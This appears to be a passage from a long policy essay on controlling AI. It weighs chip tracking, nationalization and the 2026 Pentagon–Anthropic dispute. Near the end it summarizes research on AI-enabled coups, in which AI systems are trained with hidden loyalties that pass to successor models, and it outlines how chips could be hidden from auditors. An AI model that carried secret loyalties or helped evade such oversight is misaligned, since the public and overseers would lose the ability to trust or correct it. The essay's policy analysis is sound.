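| Detectability | Very low | Low for the material, high for the plants | High for large working clusters, very low for chips in storage |
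| Lifespan | Unlimited | Thousands of years or more | Usually a few years |
| Ordinary uses | Savings, jewellery, dentistry | Research and, later, electricity | Almost every AI service, and much scientific computing |
| Substitutes | Paper money, for most purposes | Almost none for a bomb | Slower chips in larger numbers, or better algorithms |
| Foreign supply | Mines and an open market in London | Uranium mines, and plants that rivals could build | Factories in Taiwan and a growing industry in China |

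The number of holders a government must deal with depends on which chips it wants. If it needs only the great majority of computing capacity, it can deal with a small group of companies, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its contractors. If it needs every cluster above 16 chips, it also has to find university departments, start-ups and small businesses, which is more like the Treasury's task with gold in 1933.

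Large groups of AI chips are likewise easier to detect than small ones. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such a site needs large power lines, which satellites can photograph. Sixteen chips use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. A chip in storage uses no power and is as hard to find as a gold coin.

The short lifespan of chips helps the government. Hidden gold kept its value, but a chip hidden for ten years will probably be obsolete or broken. A government that controlled the factories would therefore control most of the useful stock within several years, even if it never found the old chips. It would lose part of this advantage if it stopped the production of better chips, because the hidden ones would then go out of date more slowly.

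Chips are harder to replace than gold coins. A depositor who gave up a gold coin could buy the same groceries with a banknote, but an AI company that gives up its chips can't easily replace them, since linking many weak processors wastes much of their computing power. However, a developer who finds a more efficient way to train needs fewer chips, whereas the makers of the first atomic bombs could not have found a way to do without most of their plutonium.

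Foreign supply limited the earlier controls on both gold and uranium. Gold owners could see a higher price in London, and the Soviet Union built its own reactors. The United States is in one way in a weaker position with chips, because the leading factories are in Taiwan. China is also working to end its dependence on American technology.

### Model weights remain after a surrender

A company could hand in every chip it owned and still keep its models, because it can copy the weights, whereas someone who handed in a gold bar no longer had it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies, because developers run several instances of a model on different chips and save its weights at intervals.

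A company that deleted a model would struggle to prove it to a foreign government. Barnett, a MIRI researcher who also worked on the draft agreement, calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone might still have extracted the weights from the hardware without leaving a record.

Nuclear secrets were also easy to copy, but Soviet engineers who had Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb still had to produce the plutonium. A thief with model weights needs far less equipment. Developers may use 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but according to Barnett, a single cluster of a few chips can run it. A cluster that small could fall below MIRI's limit and escape inspection.

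Chip controls are therefore much better at preventing new models than at recalling existing ones. Barnett concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe. Afterwards, they would have to monitor how people use even small groups of chips.

### Ordinary uses and the danger of authoritarian control

Opponents of strict chip control reject the uranium comparison because it is harder to inspect how chips are used without invading users' privacy. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can check that it goes only into power stations without knowing what people do with the electricity. Chips do the general-purpose work themselves, so an inspector checking for dangerous uses may have to look at what users are doing. Critics say no known technical method detects only the dangerous work and keeps everyone else's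 private.

Their larger worry is that whoever ran such a system would control a resource the whole economy depends on. A government that was already weakening its country's democratic institutions could use that power to stay in office permanently. On this view, the system might be more dangerous than the threat it was meant to prevent, although milder measures such as export controls and checks on buyers could still be justified.

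The privacy objection is strongest for controls on how people use models. Training can look different from use, even to an outside observer, because the chips have to exchange much more data with one another. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slower cables, so that they can run a finished model but can't train a large new one. Enforcing this limit wouldn't require reading users' messages.

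Existing tools for recognizing AI training are less dependable. Ansari reports that software has identified training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Even without disguise, if one job in a thousand is a training run and the software wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, inspectors will get about 50 false alarms for each real case. Ansari also finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as tamper-proof meters inside chips, are the least developed. One estimate is 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide use.

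Scher and colleagues respond to the worry about authoritarianism by arguing that, without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might end up controlling it. This is a serious reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it has much less force for people who think the technology is distant, since they would be accepting a real concentration of power to prevent one that is still hypothetical.

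### Scott Alexander's defence of Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a more permissive scheme. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under an agreement called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that each country puts at least 98.5 percent of its chips in sites that the other can audit, and auditors in the factories make sure that new chips go there too. Training continues under a ceiling that the two governments gradually raise.

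Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres would need strong protection against hackers. Those that train models would also have to publish basic facts about their work and prove they were running the code they had declared. Eventually, either government would be able to halt the chips remotely.

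Some readers called this an Orwellian dystopia. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and worked on Plan A, replied there the same month in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the rules with those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. American drug factories and pharmacies register, undergo inspections and guard their stock, and pharmacies record each sale in a state database. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and most people never notice the system.

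Alexander expects Plan A to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent and to make the chip industry more heavily regulated than about 95% of industries in the country. The 95% estimate is rough, since he first guessed 75% and a chip expert suggested the higher number.

Nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. Plan A estimates that a secret project would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to tax the devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

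He also points out that the Trump administration introduced several similar requirements in January 2026 with almost no public protest. For example, chipmakers had to check their customers' identities and security and have outside laboratories test the chips' performance. These rules governed sales of certain chips to China, so they are only limited evidence that Americans would accept such checks at home.

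Alexander answers the fear of surveillance better than the fear of concentrated power. The medicine comparison is a good guide to what registration and inspection would involve for a factory, but it has no equivalent of the remote switch, because no official can shut down every pharmacy in the country at once. If two rival governments held the switch, neither could train AI models in secret, but a government could still turn off a domestic critic's data centre.

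Alexander concedes some of this. Plan A would ban the training of new models with openly available weights after 2030, which he acknowledges would be a real loss of freedom. To spread power more widely, the plan would also require companies to publish their research so that others with the same computing power could build comparable models. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the publication requirement. Opponents fear something close to this, and the chip rules would not prevent it.

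### How tracking could become impossible

The gold controls met their aim despite much evasion. Chip controls have much less room for error, because the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips. If a country had the equivalent of ten million H100s and Plan A's auditors found 98.5 percent of them, the remaining 150,000, in one well-connected data centre, could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two hours. Satellites would probably detect a site that large, so anyone hiding the chips would have to scatter them and find a way to train across many sites.

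Developers are getting better at distributed training, which Barnett treats as one of the main ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The largest successful decentralized run so far has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of leading models, according to Alexander, but large companies and small groups continue to publish better methods. Governments could respond by lowering the size limit for exempt clusters, capping their memory or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each of these measures would extend controls further into ordinary computing.

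Smuggling adds chips that appear in nobody's records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. American investigators have caught some of this trade. In one case, the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. The smuggling has continued, and *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes shipments to both China and Russia. Governments might also hide chips. Barnett suggests that a state expecting a ban could stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

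Algorithmic progress could make chip tracking ineffective even if nobody hid any chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. If this continued until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, there would be no practical limit left to enforce. Barnett rates this kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. Plan A's requirement to publish research therefore looks risky, since the published methods would also help anyone who had kept chips out of the audited sites.

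Barnett argues that there may be no clear warning before tracking becomes impossible, and he doesn't claim to know when that will happen. He therefore recommends cheap measures now, such as requiring new chips to report their location and restricting exports of the machines that make them. He also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. These buyers would lose some independence, but a later government would have far fewer owners to find than the Treasury did in 1933.

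## Nationalization and the Manhattan Project as models for controlling AI companies

Chip controls would leave AI companies in charge of the models they have already trained. Some writers want the government to control the companies, and many of them cite the Manhattan Project. Some use the comparison to argue that the government should help build advanced AI before China does, while others use it to argue that the government should take a dangerous technology away from private owners.

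### A call to race and a call for public control

In its 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to win the race for advanced AI. In February 2025, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes both as examples of a comparison now widespread in government and the press.

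The commission wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give AI top priority in defence supplies. It did not propose taking over any company.

Charles Jennings, who had run an AI company, drew the opposite lesson in 2023. He proposed that the government nationalize advanced AI and put it under a commission modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission. Ackerman's column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. Many readers thought he was asking for a bailout, and one cited the large sums France paid when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing because the issue was sovereignty.

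*AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025) instead recommends the approach of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, under which private companies developed nuclear power and one federal agency regulated them. The article credits this arrangement with American leadership in commercial nuclear technology. That gives the arrangement too much credit, since companies were slow to build reactors at their own expense.

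The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for controlling AI companies. Scientists urged the government to start it because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued, and the United States used the bombs against Japan. A race can therefore continue after the main reason for it has disappeared. The project is also a poor model of public control, because the army hid it from the public and nearly all of Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that Congress created in 1946, is a better model for having elected officials supervise AI.

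### Control through many smaller measures

The researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in 2024 that the government was unlikely to create a single large AI project. They expected "soft nationalization", in which officials gradually add controls as their security concerns grow. They described thirteen groups of measures. The mildest include reporting requirements and cybersecurity rules. Stronger ones would let officials classify research, decide who gets computing power, restrict where key researchers may work, or take part in running a company.

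They gave several reasons why outright ownership was less likely. Google and Microsoft were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their business. American officials generally prefer private competition. The government also mainly wants to control particular uses, such as cyberattacks and weapons development, which it can do without owning a company's chatbot or office software.

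Critics replied that these obstacles matter only while officials see AI as an ordinary technology, and that a president who believed superintelligence was close would tell his lawyers to find a way around them. Those who had raised the obstacles answered that officials would take years to become that worried and would try smaller measures in the meantime. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what would happen as superintelligence gets close, and much less about the next few years.

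The Cairo Review describes the likely order of the measures. The government would first demand information about models and training, then require permission for certain training runs or releases. Next, it would bring companies into classified work and direct some of their computing capacity. It would consider ownership only if all this failed or a crisis occurred. The article names four events that could speed up the process: a model with recognized dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

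According to the same article, the Chinese state has less reason to seize companies because it can already steer them through registration rules, data laws, party channels and access to computing power. This supports Cheng and Katzke's main point that a government gains little from owning a company if it has enough other ways to make it obey.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to change the terms on which it used Anthropic's model Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed account.

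American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

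These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the military was using Claude.

The dispute came to a head within ten days:

- On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.
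- On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some agencies to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- On 4 March, Anthropic received a formal letter, dated the day before, that designated it a supply chain risk.

On the morning of 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had signed a memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

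Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because to use the Defense Production Act he would have had to treat Claude as essential to national defence, while the supply chain label marked it as a danger. The government excluded the company rather than trying to compel it. Officials therefore didn't have to defend a doubtful reading of the act in court, but they gave up a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities".

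### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains. Congress passed the first in 2010 to protect military computer systems from sabotage. The second, from 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions made under it.

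| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticizing it | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
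| Notice | The government had to hear Anthropic first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had almost no evidence. Its only explanation was Michael's four-page memorandum, which he wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings users cannot see. The government's continued talks with Anthropic, including about using the company's newer Mythos model, made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but held that it could not punish the company for its criticism.

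The D.C. Circuit majority did not think Anthropic had bad intentions either, but it held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The judges also looked at different parts of the technical problem. Anthropic cannot change or switch off a copy of Claude that the military already has, which addresses the fear that it might disable the model during an operation. But Anthropic decides how to train the next version, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the department can't rely forever on systems "trapped in amber". A military that wants the latest model therefore has to trust its maker or test each new version thoroughly enough not to need to. The department and its cloud providers already tested every version before use, and the department didn't explain in its memorandum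 why such tests would miss a hidden change.

Former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court. Thayer (2026) sided with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a company supplying essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll office, as Hegseth's announcement did.

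Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected it to agree, because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's decision remained in force (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

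The journalist Kevin Roose worried that the dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization, according to Futurism. Excluding a company has one advantage for a government over nationalizing it, because the government can apply heavy pressure without buying anything. But Anthropic kept both restrictions, so the government had punished the company without gaining control over what it made.

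### Government access before release

In 2026 officials also became more involved in deciding when companies could release new models. In June Trump signed an executive order that let companies voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for 30 days before release. The order did not create a licensing system. The Cairo Review reports that executives nevertheless came to believe the government expected early access and regular consultation.

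Around the same time, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, after officials learned of a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. No law clearly established who should decide, so cloud providers, intelligence agencies, White House officials and the company seem to have improvised.

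In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force that will consult AI companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure. Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn went further, mentioning "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which the Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning.

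Cheng and Katzke were largely right that the government would gain influence over AI companies without taking them over. It did so through contracts, early access and pressure. The process was less deliberate than they expected. They thought officials would choose measures that met a security need and avoid holding back American AI, but in the Anthropic dispute, the government tried to cut one of the country's leading AI companies off from federal agencies and military contractors over two contract terms.

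### How AI companies differ from the atomic project of 1942

The army could start the Manhattan Project without taking over an industry, because no atomic industry existed. Nobody owned a working bomb or had customers for one. The army condemned land for its sites and hired companies to build the plants. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up any patents.

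Private companies already own the best AI models. By contrast, the government largely funded and directed the Manhattan Project and the space race, as Fortune's AI editor pointed out during the Anthropic dispute, Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports. Taking over AI companies would also cost far more. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Senator Sanders estimates that the half-share of AI companies in his bill would be worth $7 trillion, about 200 times as much. Ackerman avoids this cost by refusing to pay, but the Defense Production Act, which he wants to use, no longer covers requisitions, and the Takings Clause would still apply to any new law.

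AI also has a mass market. In 1942 no hospital or shop depended on nuclear fission, so General Groves could run the programme for a single military purpose. By February 2026 the Treasury, NASA, the health department and the Department of Veterans Affairs were using Claude or had access to it, and each had to cut it off or find a replacement after Trump's order. These agencies were only part of the government, and they lost only one of several suppliers. Officials who took over a whole AI company would also become responsible for all its private customers, including those with no connection to national security.

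The United States had a single atomic bomb project in wartime, but several American companies now compete to develop AI. Competition weakens the case for a takeover, because a government that dislikes one company's terms can go to another. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors", and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Competition also makes a takeover harder, because if the government nationalized only one company, the others would carry on. To create anything like the Manhattan Project, the government would have to merge or supervise several companies.

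The hardest difference to overcome between AI and these precedents is that AI models spread as software. Taking over a company would not recover copies people had already downloaded or give the government control over Chinese developers who publish strong models. The Cairo Review warns that frequent American intervention may increase demand for Chinese models, because customers will want models that Washington cannot restrict.

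Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison hides this problem. When a president decides to use a nuclear weapon, the damage follows directly, but the worst damage from an AI company's decision to release a model may come later, from users the company has never met. She cites two other writers who argue that nothing in the history of nuclear weapons resembles releasing such a powerful general-purpose technology to the public.

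Supporters of nationalization could answer that this makes the state more necessary, since only a government could stop every American company from releasing a dangerous model. That is true, but a government needs only authority over releases, not ownership. The U.S. government already had Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5 without owning any of the company. The Manhattan Project is a better guide to controlling a model that nobody has released, because officials can still guard the only copies and control who uses them.

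### Stagnation, politics and speech

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes full nationalization of AI companies and smaller government stakes in them. He argues that competing companies discover what works by trying many ideas, and that officials would replace this process with reviews and favours. He also thinks a takeover would discourage private investment, which he considers America's main advantage over China.

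The Manhattan Project is partial evidence against Thierer's argument, because it produced a working bomb in about three years. But the army knew exactly what it wanted, and cost hardly mattered. His argument is stronger for AI products that millions of people use in different ways, because no official could list all the valuable uses in advance. It is unlikely to persuade people who think AI is advancing too fast, since they would welcome a slower pace.

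Thierer's second objection is that politics would corrupt decisions. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come under pressure to protect its existing companies. President Carter put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that the best way to help passengers was to abolish the board.

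This example concerns private airlines under public regulation, so it counts more directly against soft nationalization than against public ownership. Privately owned AI companies that depend on officials for contracts, power supplies and permission to release models have a strong reason to please them, and officials have a reason to protect the companies they rely on. A state-owned company would not need to lobby for its owners' profits. Thierer answers that state-owned companies have their own problems with patronage and political interference, and he cites reports by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

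Thierer is most worried about speech. Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organization, warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could distort knowledge as well as censor it. Thierer describes a recent case in which the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. Since officials can threaten companies they do not own, private ownership would not protect AI companies unless the law also limits what officials can demand. Thierer prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone, which give officials fewer chances to single out a company.

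Schneier and Sanders have more faith in public ownership. They point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to protect society from corporate AI, and argue that the market then drew both companies into the behaviour they had wanted to prevent. A public owner could aim for democratic values instead of profit. But the same history is also a reason for caution about public ownership, because it shows that an organization's founding purpose may not survive the pressures on it, and governments face strong pressures too.

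### Would state control disperse power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. It assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

They start from the premise that every ruler now depends on soldiers to obey orders, civil servants to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of these people refuse, a coup fails. Advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways.

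AI could help one person or a small group take power in three ways. First, a leader could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to him. The danger is greatest in the army, where robots and drones could obey orders that human soldiers would refuse. Second, someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties. For example, a chief executive could have the company's AI researchers train the next generation of models to serve him while appearing to serve the public, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors. Third, a few people could get exclusive access to the best models and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking to take power before anyone else had equally good ones.

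Nationalization could increase the first danger, because the president who commands the armed forces would also command the developers of their AI, and no outside company could refuse the work. Davidson and colleagues think the second danger, secret loyalties, comes mainly from leaders inside AI projects. Nationalization might reduce it if public auditors could inspect the models, but the new managers could also build in secret loyalties. The third danger, exclusive access, depends on how many projects there are. Several companies with similar models can check one another, whoever owns them, but a single national project would give its leaders exclusive access even if everyone involved had good intentions at the start.

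Anthropic's two restrictions concerned surveillance of citizens and autonomous weapons. A private supplier that refuses to help with either makes it slightly harder for a government to abuse its power. This protection is weak, because Anthropic could not check whether the military kept to the contract, and the military could turn to other suppliers. Hegseth asked only for lawful uses, but a government that wanted to abuse AI would itself initially decide which uses were lawful.

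### The power that executives already have

Leaving AI in private hands also leaves much power with people whom nobody elected. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier Forever Wars post by Ackerman, argues that only the state is powerful enough to match the AI companies' owners, and that these owners are trying to make the state dependent on them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid", but he was back within days, which suggests that the public would have little chance of removing an AI company's leader.

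The American president alone can order a nuclear strike, and polls find that most Americans dislike this arrangement. Gibbons thinks the heads of AI companies are in a similar position when they decide to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She finds the nuclear analogy useful when it draws attention to this danger.

Hegseth made the same argument in February, when he wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives," would decide what the armed forces do. He and Ackerman agree on little else, but both object to private owners setting limits for an elected government. The objection is persuasive for battlefield decisions. Anthropic accepted it in principle, and Amodei's statement of 26 February said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

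This argument for nationalization leaves out that a government has police, courts and an army, which Altman and Amodei don't. Voters can remove a president, but only at elections, and a president with exclusive access to superhuman AI might find ways to avoid losing one. Nationalizing AI companies would transfer their executives' power to the presidency, which is already the most powerful office in the country. Ackerman's choice of the Defense Production Act makes this worse, because the act gives its powers to the president rather than to Congress or an independent board. Jennings's commission would be safer in this respect if its members could refuse a president's orders.

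Davidson and colleagues recommend measures that do not depend on who owns the companies. AI projects should write and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several outside groups. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

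Some of these safeguards could work inside a nationalized company. Congress could require outside audits, for example, and give courts and opposition members access to the same models as the president. Buying from independent suppliers would not work if the government nationalized the whole industry, because it would own every American supplier.

It could also fail even if every company remained private. Having several suppliers restrains a government only if some can refuse its demands without being ruined. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, the defence secretary can exclude a supplier that insists on limits he considers a risk, even if it has been open about them and has no hostile motive. He could keep excluding suppliers until only those that had accepted his terms were left.
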